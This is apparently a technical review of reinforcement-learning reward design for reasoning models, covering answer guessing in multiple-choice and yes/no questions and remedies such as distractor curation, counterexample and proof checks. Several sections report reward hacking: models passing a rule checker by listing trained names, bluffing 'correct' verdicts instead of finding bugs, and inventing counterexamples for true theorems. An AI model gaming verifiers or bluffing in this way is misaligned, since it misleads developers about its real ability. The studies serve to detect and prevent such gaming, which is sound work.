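A structured answer can still be easy to guess. An early draft of one problem stated that one potential is never greater than another, then asked for the inequality that relates the two free energies, F and F′. The answer is F′ ≤ F, and a model that guessed the direction of the sign would be right half the time. The revised problem asks for a lower and an upper bound on F − F′. The upper bound is an integral that a model would have to derive. The revision step was meant to make problems harder, and here it also made the answer harder to guess.

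Answers to open-ended questions are much harder to check. Aggarwal and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a small model with no previous reasoning training, on the collection with three different checkers. Its average score over eight tests started at 13.31%. It rose to only 16.30% with math-verify and to 31.80% with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, but fell to 9.54% with general-verifier, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained specifically to compare answers.

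General-verifier had looked fairly reliable before the training. It agreed with human annotators on 83% of 168 difficult cases, though about one in six of the answers it accepted were wrong. When the researchers repeated the training on competition problems with mostly numeric answers, all three checkers led to similar scores, between 28.67% and 30.45%. So a developer who rewrites questions to have short numeric answers can use a checker that needs little compute, whereas the Principia approach requires a large model to grade 8,192 responses at every training step.

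Training on the Principia Collection with the strong judge improved all four models that Aggarwal and colleagues tried. On PrincipiaBench, their test of problems whose answers are mathematical objects, the gains ranged from 7.22 points for a model that already had reasoning training to 18.35 points for Qwen3-4B-Base. The larger gains partly reflect weak starting points. Qwen3-4B-Base began at 18.09% on GPQA-Diamond, worse than guessing at random on this four-option science test. It must often have failed to give a readable answer, so some of the improvement probably came from learning to finish its responses properly.

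The most useful experiment for the question of guessing compared answer formats. Aggarwal and colleagues generated two more datasets on the same topics, one with numbers as answers and one with four, six or ten options per question. They then trained Qwen3-4B-Base on each:

| Answers in training | PrincipiaBench (no options) | SuperGPQA subset (with options) | GPQA-Diamond (with options) | AIME 2024 (numbers) | Average of all eight tests |
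|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 11.31% | 20.46% | 18.09% | 12.50% | 13.31% |
| Mathematical objects | 29.66% | 45.53% | 43.56% | 22.71% | 31.80% |
| Numbers | 27.34% | 46.10% | 43.50% | 26.98% | 31.19% |
| Multiple choice | 24.96% | 34.74% | 29.29% | 17.71% | 25.15% |

Multiple-choice training gave the worst results on every test, including multiple-choice ones. A model trained only on multiple-choice questions scored just four points above chance on GPQA-Diamond, while models trained without options scored 14 points higher than it did. Aggarwal and colleagues suspect that the training rewarded shortcuts based on the options, and that the model then relied on these instead of deriving answers.

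Numeric answers averaged only 0.61 points lower than mathematical objects and scored higher on AIME 2024, so most of the benefit seems to come from removing the multiple-choice options. The more complex answers mainly help a model that will have to produce them itself.

Adding multiple-choice questions to the other two formats also lowered the average score, from 29.92% for a model trained on objects and numbers to 28.39% for one trained on all three formats. The researchers got better results by training a separate model on each format and averaging their parameters, but including the multiple-choice model still lowered the score from 33.23% to 31.95%.

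This is much stronger evidence for open-ended questions than the comparisons on MathQA or in *Nemotron-CrossThink*, though it comes from one small model. The three datasets covered the same topics with different problems, so the multiple-choice problems may have been easier or less instructive for reasons other than their format. A language model also wrote their answer options. If many of the wrong options were implausible, better ones might have prevented some of the damage.

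## The case for keeping the options and strengthening the wrong ones

Examiners write wrong options to attract people who make particular mistakes. Guo and colleagues argue that this makes the options worth keeping in training. A model that confuses two similar diseases will pick the wrong one and get no reward, and the update then makes that confusion less likely. A model can also make this mistake on an open-ended question, so the options help only if they lead it to make mistakes it would otherwise seldom make. Keeping the options also means that the checker still only has to compare letters, and that the developer can use questions that don't work in open-ended form.

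Guo and colleagues' formula for the chance rate, (1 − λ)·s + λ/n, suggests two ways to reduce guessing. Adding options lowers λ/n, the part due to blind picks. Making the wrong options more tempting lowers s, which is how strongly the model favours the right option when its reasoning is flawed. In the earlier four-option example, where λ and s were both 0.5, the chance rate was 37.5%. Increasing the number of options to ten lowers it to 30%, while keeping four options and reducing s to 0.2 lowers it to 22.5%.

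### Whether more options help

To test the number of options, Guo and colleagues took 9,417 ten-option questions from MMLU-Pro and deleted wrong options at random to make versions with two, four, six and eight. They trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2-7B on each version of 8,004 questions, then tested every trained model on every version of the other 1,413. These are the scores on three of the five tests:

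| Options in training | Llama, 2-option test | Llama, 6-option test | Llama, 10-option test | Qwen2, 2-option test | Qwen2, 6-option test | Qwen2, 10-option test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80.27% | 60.50% | 52.44% | 77.61% | 56.34% | 46.66% |
| 4 | 79.95% | 63.79% | 56.19% | 72.15% | 58.22% | 48.57% |
| 6 | 79.57% | 64.07% | 57.87% | 71.17% | 57.49% | 49.68% |
| 8 | 76.76% | 63.93% | 58.17% | 67.68% | 56.34% | 48.37% |
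| 10 | 76.98% | 63.32% | 58.61% | 68.68% | 57.82% | 50.07% |

On the ten-option test, Llama did better the more options it had trained with. Guo and colleagues attribute this to matching formats, because models generally did best on tests with about as many options as they had seen in training. A lower chance of guessing correctly during training could also explain that result, but not the two-option results, where training with two options beat training with ten by 3.3 points for Llama and 8.9 for Qwen2.

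Part of the mismatch is a learned preference for the letters A and B, so some of the low score on the ten-option test doesn't reflect how well the model reasons. After two-option training, in which only A and B had earned rewards, both models picked those letters too often on ten-option questions, even though the right answers were spread evenly over the ten letters.

The lower chance rate may still explain part of the result. Six options is equally far from two and ten, so neither training format has an obvious advantage on the six-option test. Training with ten options gave higher scores on that test than training with two, by 2.8 points for Llama and 1.5 for Qwen2. The full cross-table allows four such comparisons per model. Training with more options gave the higher score in seven of the eight, and the average difference across all eight was 0.8 points in its favor. This is weak evidence,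 because each score has a standard error of about 1.3 points and six is proportionally closer to ten than to two.

A test with a larger model, Qwen2.5-14B, is more informative because it includes the scores before training, which were 81.88% with two options and 62.63% with ten. Two-option training added 4.25 points on the two-option test but only 0.29 on the ten-option test. Ten-option training added 5.31 points on the ten-option test and 1.91 on the two-option test. The gains were larger when training and test had the same number of options, but ten-option training carried over better to the other test. That could be because fewer lucky guesses earned a reward, or because choosing among ten options takes more knowledge.

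Developers can add options to questions that have too few. When Qwen2-7B wrote eight more wrong options for each two-option question and then trained on the expanded questions, its ten-option score rose from 46.66% to 50.71%, slightly above the 50.07% it reached with the original ten options. With the same method, Llama's score rose from 52.44% to 56.12%, still below the 58.61% it reached with the original options. Options written by stronger models worked no better than those each model wrote for itself. Guo and colleagues conclude that most of the gain comes from matching the format, though the added options also lowered the chance of guessing correctly. They suspect that Llama's remaining gap comes from the quality of the new options.

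### Weak and strong wrong options

Guo and colleagues measure the strength of a wrong option by how often a model falls for it. The model answers a question eight times, and an option's strength is its share of the wrong answers. To test whether strength matters, they trained on two-option questions that paired the right answer with the weakest of the original nine wrong options, the strongest, or a random one. The ten-option test then gave these scores:

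| Wrong option kept in training | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 49.36% | 39.87% |
| Random | 52.44% | 46.66% |
| Strongest | 53.22% | 46.98% |

A random guess is right half the time in every row, so the number of options can't explain these differences. The weakest options lowered scores by 3.1 and 6.8 points compared with random ones, while the strongest raised them by only 0.8 and 0.3, which is within sampling error. This supports removing obviously wrong options much more than making the others as tempting as possible.

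A wrong option that is hard for one model to rule out may be easy for another. Training on the wrong options that the much larger DeepSeek-V3.1 picked as strongest gave scores of 51.13% for Llama and 46.41% for Qwen2, slightly lower than training on random options.

Weak options may have harmed training mainly by making the questions too easy, which has little to do with lucky guesses. When the models trained on them, the share of questions with all eight responses right rose quickly, and such questions contribute no reward signal. The responses also became shorter.

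However, Guo and colleagues found that replacing weak options reduced lucky successes. On MedQA, a set of questions from the US medical licensing exam, the rate fell from 26.0% to 11.0%, about as large a reduction as they found when going from two options to ten.

We can use these rates to roughly estimate the chance rate. Before training, the two models answered about 53% of MedQA's test questions correctly. If they did equally well on the annotated questions, 47% of responses were wrong and 26% were right by luck, so 73% had flawed reasoning. About 36% of those flawed responses ended on the right letter, well above the 25% expected from blind picks. The same calculation with the new options gives at most 19%. Flawed reasoning would then reach the right answer less often than a blind pick, as the formula predicts when s is low.

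### Iterative Distractor Curation

Guo and colleagues used these findings to develop Iterative Distractor Curation (IDC), a method that rewrites a question's wrong options before training but leaves the question and the right answer unchanged.

1. The policy answers the question several times, giving only a letter. IDC keeps the wrong options that it picked at least once.
2. If this leaves too few, a second model writes enough new ones to fill the gaps. The policy answers again, and IDC keeps each new option that draws at least one wrong answer.
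3. Once there are enough, the second model writes one candidate to replace the weakest option. The replacement goes ahead only if the candidate proves stronger when the policy answers again.
4. After seven rounds of filling and replacing, IDC looks back over every version of the question. It selects the versions with the most working wrong options and, among those, the one that the policy got right least often. Original options fill any remaining gaps.

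For about 10,000 questions, this took around 1.5 hours on eight GPUs, compared with 18 to 20 hours for training. Qwen2.5-32B wrote the new options in the main experiments. When the policy wrote its own instead, Llama's average score rose from 51.90% to 52.49% and Qwen2's fell from 42.62% to 42.39%, so the method doesn't depend on a stronger model.

The paper's worked example raises doubts about the strength measure. The question describes a man who had a heart attack five days ago and now has too much oxygen in the blood of his pulmonary artery, and it asks which heart murmur a doctor would expect. The policy initially got the question right every time. The paper reports that two rounds of filling and two of replacement produced three new, effective wrong options, but they are word for word the options the question started with. This may be a slip in the write-up. If it isn't, the same options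 counted as useless at first and effective later, which would mean the measured strength depends heavily on which answers the policy happens to sample. IDC's last step would make such noise worse, because it picks the version with the lowest measured pass rate.

### How much the new options add

Guo and colleagues trained both models on MedQA and tested them on five medical benchmarks. They compared IDC with ordinary training on the original options and with three ways of making the questions open-ended: deleting the options from every question, deleting them only where the question still makes sense without them (the approach of *Nemotron-CrossThink*), and having a language model rewrite each question.

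| Training | Qwen2-7B, average | Llama-3.1-8B, average |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.39% | 48.63% |
| Original options | 40.89% | 49.45% |
| Options deleted | 40.83% | 50.46% |
| Options deleted where possible | 40.89% | 50.91% |
| Rewritten by a model | 40.36% | 50.49% |
| IDC | 42.62% | 51.90% |

The paper's headline gains of 3.23 and 3.27 points for IDC are over the untrained models. IDC beat ordinary training on the original options by 1.73 points for Qwen2 and 2.45 for Llama, and the best open-ended version by 1.73 and 0.99 points.

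Repeated runs with different random seeds don't settle whether IDC beats ordinary training. Guo and colleagues report three runs of each, but the averages labelled as ordinary training, 39.33% and 48.59%, nearly match the scores of the untrained models. They are also below the 40.89% and 49.45% reported for ordinary training in the main results. Either the label is wrong or ordinary training barely improved the models in the repeated runs. The three IDC runs agreed closely, with a standard deviation of 0.24 points.

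The advantage was smaller for Qwen2.5-14B. Ordinary training brought its average to 53.91%, while IDC brought it to between 54.75% and 55.26%, depending on which model wrote the options. In a separate test on law questions, IDC beat ordinary training by 2.73 points over three runs, but the test set had only about 100 questions, so the gain is roughly three questions.

All five benchmarks limit the possible answers, which favours a method that trains with options. Four are multiple choice. In the fifth, PubMedQA, each answer is yes, no or maybe (Jin, Dhingra and Liu, *PubMedQA*, 2019), although Guo and colleagues describe it as a short-answer test. *MedZERO* (2026), a method for training medical models on questions they generate themselves, lists it as a three-option test. Always giving the most common answer would score 55.2% on PubMedQA.

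IDC did worse than open-ended training in only one comparison, on PubMedQA, where Llama scored 77.60% after IDC and between 78.30% and 78.80% after open-ended training. Guo and colleagues attribute the difference to format, because the open-ended models had practised short answers. But choosing among three options isn't much like writing an answer freely, and differences of about a point could easily be chance.

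The results therefore show that IDC helps models answer multiple-choice questions, but not whether it works better than open-ended training when a model has to produce its own answer. They only partly agree with Aggarwal and colleagues, who found multiple-choice training worse than open-ended training even on multiple-choice tests. Here, Llama gained more from open-ended training than from training with the original options, but Qwen2 did not. Perhaps the wrong options in licensing exams are better than those a language model wrote for Aggarwal and colleagues.

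### Wrong options that turn out to be right

A model used to find the most plausible wrong answers will sometimes return a second correct answer instead. A capable policy should be likely to choose that answer, so IDC's strength measure would favour it. Training would then penalise the policy for giving a correct answer.

To avoid adding wrong options that are actually correct, Guo and colleagues have a language model compare each candidate option with the right answer. Across 5,000 MedQA questions, it flagged 652 candidates as equivalent, nearly all because they used another name for the same thing, such as vitamin B1 for thiamine. These came from 222 questions, or 4.44% of the questions. IDC discarded the flagged candidates and generated others.

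However, the check's instructions treat a candidate as equivalent only if its meaning is completely identical to that of the right answer, so the check catches synonyms but misses different answers that are also correct. For example, one MedQA question asks for the best treatment for a pregnant woman with a simple urinary infection, and the right option is nitrofurantoin. A model asked for a tempting alternative might well propose fosfomycin, which doctors also use in pregnancy. The check would let it through because the two drugs are not equivalent.

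Harder wrong options seem to carry more of this risk. *Difficulty-Controllable Cloze Question Distractor Generation* (2025) trained a model to write wrong options for fill-in-the-blank English questions. 0.2% of its easy options were invalid, compared with 5.1% of its hard ones. The risk may be higher in medicine, because judging whether an option is wrong can require as much knowledge as answering the question. In the heart murmur example, the model that wrote the new options attributed the correct murmur to a leaking mitral valve, but the oxygen reading points to a hole between the ventricles.

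Tempting options are especially risky when there is no trusted answer key. *Rewarding Reasoning, Not Answers* (2026) studied training that rewards whichever answer the model gives most often. To explain why this fails on medical multiple-choice questions, it compared training on free-form questions with training on four-option versions of the same questions. With four options, accuracy rose at first and then collapsed, because different mistakes led to the same wrong letter, which then became the most common answer. In free form, wrong answers were more scattered, so they were less likely to become the most common answer. Stronger wrong options would presumably make such a collapse more likely.

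### Training on ordinary exam questions

The best evidence for leaving exam options alone comes from AlphaMed, a pair of medical models described by Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) in *Beyond Distillation*. They trained Llama-3.1-8B with GRPO on 19,178 multiple-choice questions from MedQA and MedMCQA, a set of questions from Indian medical entrance exams. The model was rewarded only for putting the right letter in a box. Its MedQA score rose from 58.72% to 76.19%, and its score on MedXpertQA, a specialist-level test with ten options, rose from 13.02% to 22.14%.

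With IDC, the same model reached only 66.14% on MedQA and 19.31% on MedXpertQA. AlphaMed's larger training set isn't the main reason for the difference, because Liu and colleagues reported a gain of 15.5 points on MedQA, about twice IDC's gain, in a pilot study with only 1,200 questions. So other details of the training must matter more than the wrong options do. IDC has therefore beaten ordinary training only in a setting where ordinary training worked poorly, and it might add less to a recipe that already works well.

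Exam questions may work so well partly because many of their wrong options are already strong. Liu and colleagues had the untrained Llama answer each MedQA training question five times, and it failed all five times on 43% of them. Random guessing among four options would have failed all five times on only 24%. The model must often have chosen wrong options more frequently than chance would predict, although some failures may have been badly formatted answers.

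Training on questions with very few possible answers worked less well, but it still helped. PubMedQA's training questions are mostly yes-or-no questions that a program generated from research abstracts. Rewards on a sample of 1,200 levelled off after about 20 training steps, and doubling the sample changed the average score over six benchmarks from 55.71% to 55.58%. Doubling the MedQA sample raised the average from 58.96% to 59.88%. Liu and colleagues attribute PubMedQA's weaker results to noisy and uninformative questions, but the small answer space could be partly responsible. The 55.71% average is still about five points above the untrained model's, though some of that gain may come from learning to box its answers.

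All six of AlphaMed's benchmarks also restrict the possible answers, which Liu and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) gave twelve models 2,576 medical exam questions with and without options, and average accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9% without them. The two models with specialised medical training, both versions of Google's MedGemma, lost the most, at 40.0 and 37.6 points. *ROUNDS* (2026) found a smaller drop for medical questions, from 76.9% to 57.0%. Neither study tested AlphaMed, so we can't tell how much of its gain would remain without options.

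A developer can keep the options for grading but hide them from the policy. In *MedZERO*, the policy answers in its own words, and a second model matches the answer to the closest option. Scores averaged between 36.87% and 37.40% whether each training question had four, six or ten options. Hiding the options prevents the policy from just picking a letter, but the second model might match a vague answer to the right option, and the policy can't make useful mistakes by choosing wrong options it never sees. The *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) describes removing the options from MedQA but keeping them in MedMCQA.

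Multiple-choice training can also change how a model reasons. In *Med-RLVR*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small model with no previous instruction training, on MedQA questions with five or more options. Partway through, the model began to open its reasoning with a sentence such as "The correct answer is C" and justify the choice afterwards, and its reasoning became much shorter. When the researchers penalised this, the model revealed the answer early in other ways. They saw similar behaviour in a seven-billion-parameter model, but had not seen it reported for mathematics or coding.

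Zhang and colleagues suggest that the small answer space causes the model to state its answer early, but they didn't test this by training on the same questions without options. A model that states the answer first may know it, in which case the reward isn't due to luck, even though the written reasoning contributes nothing. The model trained with rewards scored about eight points higher on the health questions in MMLU-Pro than one trained to imitate the answers directly, so the training taught it something useful. Stronger wrong options might discourage early answers, since Guo and colleagues saw longer responses when they kept the strongest wrong option than when they kept the weakest.

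Larger models can have similar problems. Adly, Samy and Fawzy (2025, *Gazal-R1*) trained a 32-billion-parameter model to imitate worked medical reasoning, then used GRPO on multiple-choice questions alone. They report that the model could reach the right answer through illogical or factually wrong reasoning, but don't say how often. GRPO raised scores by 2.3 points on medical questions from MMLU-Pro, 2.0 on PubMedQA and 0.2 on MedQA, but lowered the MedMCQA score by 0.4. They recommend checking the reasoning steps as well as the final letter.

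## The case for demanding evidence with a yes/no answer

A developer can't make a yes-or-no question harder to guess by adding plausible wrong options or by removing the options, because only two answers are possible. Many useful questions have this form, such as whether a program is correct or whether a conclusion follows from its premises. A developer can keep these questions by requiring more than a correct verdict for reward. The model might have to get all of several related cases right, or supply a counterexample or proof that a program can check.

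### Four images for one sentence

This idea is older than reasoning models. In *Weakly Supervised Semantic Parsing with Abstract Examples*, Goldman, Latcinnik and colleagues (2017) trained a model to translate sentences into computer programs, a task called semantic parsing. Their data paired a sentence, such as "There is a small yellow item not touching any wall", with images of coloured shapes and a true-or-false label for each image. The data didn't include the right program, so the model learned only from whether its program returned the right label. A wrong program still returns the right label about half the time. For example, if an image contains a blue square and a black circle, a program that looks for a black circle returns "true" for "There is a blue square". Researchers in this field call programs that succeed by luck spurious programs.

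Each sentence came with four images, and Goldman and colleagues gave a reward only if the program returned the right label for all four. The model writes one program and the checker runs it on each image, so a correct program still passes. A program that returns random labels passes with probability 1/16, compared with 1/2 for a single image.

Rewarding each image separately cut accuracy from 85.7% to 58.2%, barely above the 55.3% from always answering "true". The share of sentences with all four labels right fell from 67.4% to 11.2%. However, the stricter reward was not enough on its own. The full method first trained the model on correct programs built from 106 hand-annotated patterns, and it reused patterns that had earned rewards on similar sentences. With neither aid, accuracy was only 53.2%, partly because an untrained model rarely finds a correct program to reinforce.

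With m independent yes-or-no variants of a question, a blind guess is right on all of them with probability 2⁻ᵐ. The formula for the reasoned share of successes then gives:

| Variants | Chance rate | Reasoned share, p_r = 0.1 | Reasoned share, p_r = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 18% | 2% |
| 4 | 6.25% | 64% | 14% |
| 7 | 0.8% | 93% | 56% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 99% | 91% |

Guessing the answers to ten variants of a yes-or-no question is about as hard as guessing a whole number from 0 to 999. But p_r becomes the probability of reasoning correctly about every variant. If the model has to answer each variant separately and is right 90% of the time, it gets all ten right only 35% of the time, so many attempts with mostly sound reasoning receive no reward.

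The calculation also fails when the variants aren't independent. Ten rewordings of one question have the same answer, so a model that always answers "yes" is as likely to pass all ten as to pass one. Mixing true and false cases only partly prevents this. If two cases are presented together and exactly one is always true, a model that guesses "yes" for one and "no" for the other will get both right half the time instead of a quarter.

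Nearly correct programs are another exception. In Goldman and colleagues' error analysis, the model sometimes dropped a condition, turning "there is a box with a yellow circle and three blue items" into a search for a box with three blue items. If such a program agrees with the correct one on 90% of images, it passes on all four images 66% of the time.

Later work on the same dataset therefore added further checks. *Enforcing Consistency in Weakly Supervised Semantic Parsing* (Gupta, Singh and Gardner, 2021) kept the four-image reward and added a bonus for translating a phrase the same way in different sentences. The share of sentences with all four labels right rose from 73.6% to 75.9%. *Weakly Supervised Semantic Parsing with Execution-based Spurious Program Filtering* (Lee, Kim and Jung, 2023) took the programs that passed and ran them on 80 more images, borrowed from similar sentences.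 These images had no labels for the original sentence, so the researchers took a majority vote among the programs and discarded those that often disagreed with it. This raised the same measure by only 1.2 points on the test sets, so labelled variants seem to provide most of the benefit.

### Renaming the objects

A model can also exploit a checker by restating the labels. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) gave models descriptions of trains, each labelled eastbound or westbound, and asked for a general rule, such as "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car". A simple checker runs the rule on the same trains. A model can pass this check by listing the eastbound trains by name, without finding any pattern.

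The researchers fix this with isomorphic perturbation testing, which gives every train and car a new name, keeps their colours and other properties, and runs the same rule again. A real rule still works, but a list of the old names fails. The second check takes very little extra compute because the model doesn't have to write another response.

Across 1,000 tasks, GPT-5-nano gave 368 answers that passed the first check and failed the second, while GPT-5 gave four. Helff and colleagues describe these shortcuts as specific to models trained with verifiable rewards, since models without that training gave none. But two of the three Olmo models that had the training also gave none, so it doesn't always produce shortcuts.

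Their controlled experiment is better evidence. They trained two copies of a seven-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model for about 500 steps, one with the simple checker and one with the renaming check. In the run trained with the simple checker, the rewards under the two checks rose together until about step 250 and then separated, ending about 3.5 points apart on a ten-point scale. In the run trained with the renaming check, the gap stayed near zero. Each checker was used in only one run, on one kind of task, but the difference is large and the runs differed only in the checker.

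Renaming doesn't reduce the chance rate the way four different images do. If every eastbound train happens to have both a red car and a short car, a rule based on the wrong property passes under any set of names. Catching that mistake requires new trains that have one property but not the other.

### Counterexamples for faulty programs

For some questions, a model can prove one of the two answers with a single example. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Verdict*, trained a model to judge whether programs written for coding contests were correct. The model could run its own tests but couldn't see the official ones. In the training data, 85% of the programs were faulty, so always rejecting them would be right 85% of the time. When the researchers rewarded only the verdict, the reward rose during training, but accuracy on separate validation programs stayed between 56% and 58%. Average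 tool calls per response fell from 4.9 to below one, which suggests that the model had mostly stopped testing.

The final reward gave only 0.05 for correctly rejecting a program without evidence. The model could earn another 0.15 for producing a legal test input, 0.75 if the program failed on that input, and 0.05 for naming the type of failure. Correctly accepting a program earned 1.00 with no evidence, because no single test can establish that a program is correct. Always rejecting would now earn an average of 0.04, and always accepting would earn 0.15.

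After training with this reward, the model found a working counterexample for 62.67% of faulty programs, up from 40.61%. Its verdict accuracy on a new benchmark rose from 71.41% to 87.41%. Deng and colleagues report results for the verdict-only run on different programs, so these figures don't measure how much the evidence requirement contributed.

The model could still guess that a program was correct, so the researchers tried subtracting 0.5 from the reward when it wrongly accepted one. On the harder half of the benchmark, the share of accepted programs that were correct rose from 77.78% to 80.98%, but the share of correct programs that the model recognised fell from 76.67% to 62.86%. The researchers did not use the penalty when training the final model.

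A model can also produce valid evidence by luck, since one that tries enough inputs will sometimes break a program without understanding the bug. When three competitive programmers checked the model's explanations, its counterexamples had worked in 71.6% of the cases where the diagnosis was correct and in 10.3% of those where it was wrong or empty.

### When bluffing pays more

If one verdict needs evidence and the other doesn't, the model may learn to give the easier one. *Honesty Is a Race* derives a condition for when this happens. The model receives a reward of r for calling a function buggy with a valid counterexample, zero if the counterexample fails, and b for calling the function correct. A developer would normally run tests and withhold b if any test failed. The experiments skipped the tests so that every buggy function represented one whose bug the tests would miss.

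Calling such a function correct is a bluff that always pays b. An honest attempt succeeds with probability p and pays pr on average, so GRPO should favour honest attempts when pr/b > 1. For example, a small coding model produced valid counterexamples in 73.5% of its attempts. With b = 0.3, r would have to exceed about 0.41. (The experiments used a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, and including that step would move the threshold.)

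These are the results for that model, with one run at each setting:

| pr/b | Buggy functions called buggy | Correct functions called correct |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 66% | 80% |
| 0.95 | 0% | 100% |
| 1.25 | 39% | 97% |
| 2.0 | 74% | 79% |
| 3.0 | 93% | 45% |

At 1.25, the model stopped reporting bugs almost entirely before it began to recover. The simple condition leaves out the correct functions in the training data, which also teach the model to answer "correct". The full condition is p̃r/b > 1 + κ, where κ measures the strength of that effect and p̃ is the success rate weighted towards functions on which the model still gives both verdicts. κ shrinks as the model's verdicts on correct functions become consistent. On code, developers have a very narrow range to work in, because pr/b has to start at about 2.1 for honesty to rise immediately, but above about 2.2 the model starts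 calling correct functions buggy.

*Honesty Is a Race* then tests whether checking the evidence matters or only the average reward does. The task is to decide whether a conclusion follows from given facts and rules. Under the checker reward, the honest "no" earns r only with a valid list of everything that does follow. The lottery reward gives r at random, regardless of the list, with a probability equal to the model's success rate before training. The two rewards therefore have the same average at first, but only the checker's average rises as the model improves.

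At pr/b = 0.95, all four models trained with the checker became less honest and then recovered. After 160 steps, they gave the honest verdict on 68% to 85% of the questions where bluffing was possible. All four lottery models ended at 1% or below. The checker had raised the success rate from 0.77 to about 0.86, enough to bring pr/b above 1. The paper calls this a race because the attempts have to improve before bluffing replaces them. At pr/b = 0.80, bluffing replaced the attempts before they improved enough, even in the models trained with the checker.

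A developer can help the model learn by starting with a larger reward for evidence and reducing it later. On a harder version of the task, three runs trained this way ended 78% to 82% honest, compared with 20% to 47% for models trained with the smaller reward from the start.

The paper tested the simple condition in seven settings, one of which rewarded the model for abstaining, and no run with pr/b above 1 collapsed. But the models had at most 3.8 billion parameters, and applying the condition requires knowing the success rate, p. In ordinary training, p varies from question to question and is lowest on the hard questions, where the incentive to guess is strongest.

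### Verdicts without a certificate

The safest reward gives no credit for a yes or no without evidence, but this only works if both answers can be backed by evidence that can be checked. When *Honesty Is a Race* used such a reward on its logic task, requiring a proof for "yes" and the full list for "no", the models stayed at least 90% honest. The same kind of reward would work for "Is 2⁶¹ − 1 prime?", because a program can check a factor for "no" and a short certificate of primality for "yes". When the question is whether a program is correct, a failing input is enough for "no", but for most programs "yes" would require a formal proof, which is usually much harder to write than a failing input is to find.

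*VeriLogic* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained models on statements that were true, false or undecided given some premises. Each response argued for all three possibilities, and a program checked the proofs that the statement was true and that it was false. The argument for "undecided" had no proof to check. Models also received a separate reward for the right final answer even if their proofs failed, so a correct guess could still be rewarded. The method beat the strongest alternatives by 1.83% to 6.39% on average, but it also let models repair failed proofs during testing, which may explain part of the gain. In simple logic problems, a model could support "undecided" by giving two situations that fit the premises, one in which the statement is true and one in which it is false.

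Partial credit for evidence can also encourage false claims. Zouak, Boukhalfa and colleagues (2026), in *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers*, trained a small model to refute false mathematical statements, using a separate checking program for each. One reward gave credit only if the model's example made the conclusion fail. The other also gave up to 0.35 for satisfying the hypotheses and following the format, and subtracted 0.30 for declining to give an example. Both rewards raised the share of statements refuted from 30% to 50%. But when the researchers showed the models true theorems in the same prompt format, the model trained with partial credit recognised only 34% as true, against 65% for the other. A true theorem has no counterexample, but under partial credit, inventing one earns a higher reward than declining. When the prompt asked directly whether the theorem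 was true, the gap narrowed, with the partial-credit model at 73% and the other at 84%.

### Proving the chosen answer

A formal proof is the strongest evidence a model can offer for an answer. In *Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers*, Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) combined choosing an answer with proving it in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Their model receives a mathematical statement with a blank for the answer, along with several candidates. It writes one proof and declares which values the proof supports. Lean then fills the blank with each of the first two declared values and checks the proof again.

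The reward doesn't score the choice separately from the proof, and it doesn't use a known answer:

- 0 if the response has the wrong format, changes the statement or uses a forbidden shortcut;
- 0.1 if the format is right but the proof fails for every declared value;
- 1 if the proof works for one value;
- 2 if it works for two or more different values.

A guess without a working proof therefore earns at most 0.1, however few candidates there are. Most of the problems have one answer, so Lin and colleagues use the reward of 2 to find bad translations from English into Lean. In one example, 12 candies go to some children who get 4 each, but the Lean version asks only for a number that divides 12. A model can then prove both 3 and 6, which shows that the translation is wrong.

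The model can also propose its own answer, which creates a loophole. If asked for all x with x² = 4, it could answer "the set of all x with x² = 4" and easily prove it correct. The researchers therefore allow new answers only when all the candidates are integers or finite decimals, and require the new answers to be integers or finite decimals too.

A valid proof supports an answer only if the statement it proves translates the problem correctly. When the researchers gave their smaller model only wrong candidates and barred it from proposing others, it still proved one of them for 6.6% of the statements. With the right answer among the candidates, it found a proof for 33.9%. Bad translations could therefore produce a noticeable share of the rewards, and a model could learn to look for them.

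Requiring proofs also rejects many correct answers. With ten attempts from each of two models, Lin and colleagues found proofs for only 46% of the statements from three open translation models. In another test, a very small model answered each problem eight times. The most common answer was right 52.9% of the time, but the smaller prover could select and prove the right answer for only 40.5% of the problems. Using the most common answer only when no proof worked gave 59.8%. In training, a reward that required a proof would give no credit for many answers that the model had reached by sound reasoning.

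Proofs also take far more computation than comparing letters. Handling all candidates in one proof was as accurate as proving them separately, and it used about 16,400 generated tokens per problem instead of 104,700. That is still a long response for one answer, and other models must first produce the candidates and translate the problem. Counterexamples take much less computation to check. Zouak and colleagues' programs took a median of 132 milliseconds, and a human reviewer agreed with 97.7% of the 177 decisions reviewed. But the checkers have to be written first. Zouak and colleagues had a language model write one for each statement, and Deng and colleagues needed experienced programmers to write input checks for all 39 problems in their benchmark.

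## The case for correcting the reward or the update rule

Examiners have a cheaper remedy for guessing than rewriting questions or checking proofs. They deduct marks for wrong answers. On a question with k options, a penalty of 1/(k − 1) brings the average score of a blind pick to zero:

1/k − ((k − 1)/k) × 1/(k − 1) = 0

With four options, deducting a third of a mark for each wrong answer gives random guessing an expected score of zero. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) lists several exams that penalise wrong answers or used to, including India's JEE and NEET entrance exams and the American SAT. Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber (2025) suggest scoring language models this way too, in *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?* They note that tests for people rarely use such scoring because it may make students anxious, but they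 don't think this is a problem for models.

### Why a penalty alone changes nothing

A student who faces a penalty for wrong answers can leave a question blank, but in ordinary verifiable-reward training a blank counts as wrong. If a right answer earns 1, a wrong answer loses c, and the model is right with probability p, its average reward is p − c(1 − p), or (1 + c)p − c. This still rises with p, so the model does best by guessing whenever it is stuck, as it did without the penalty.

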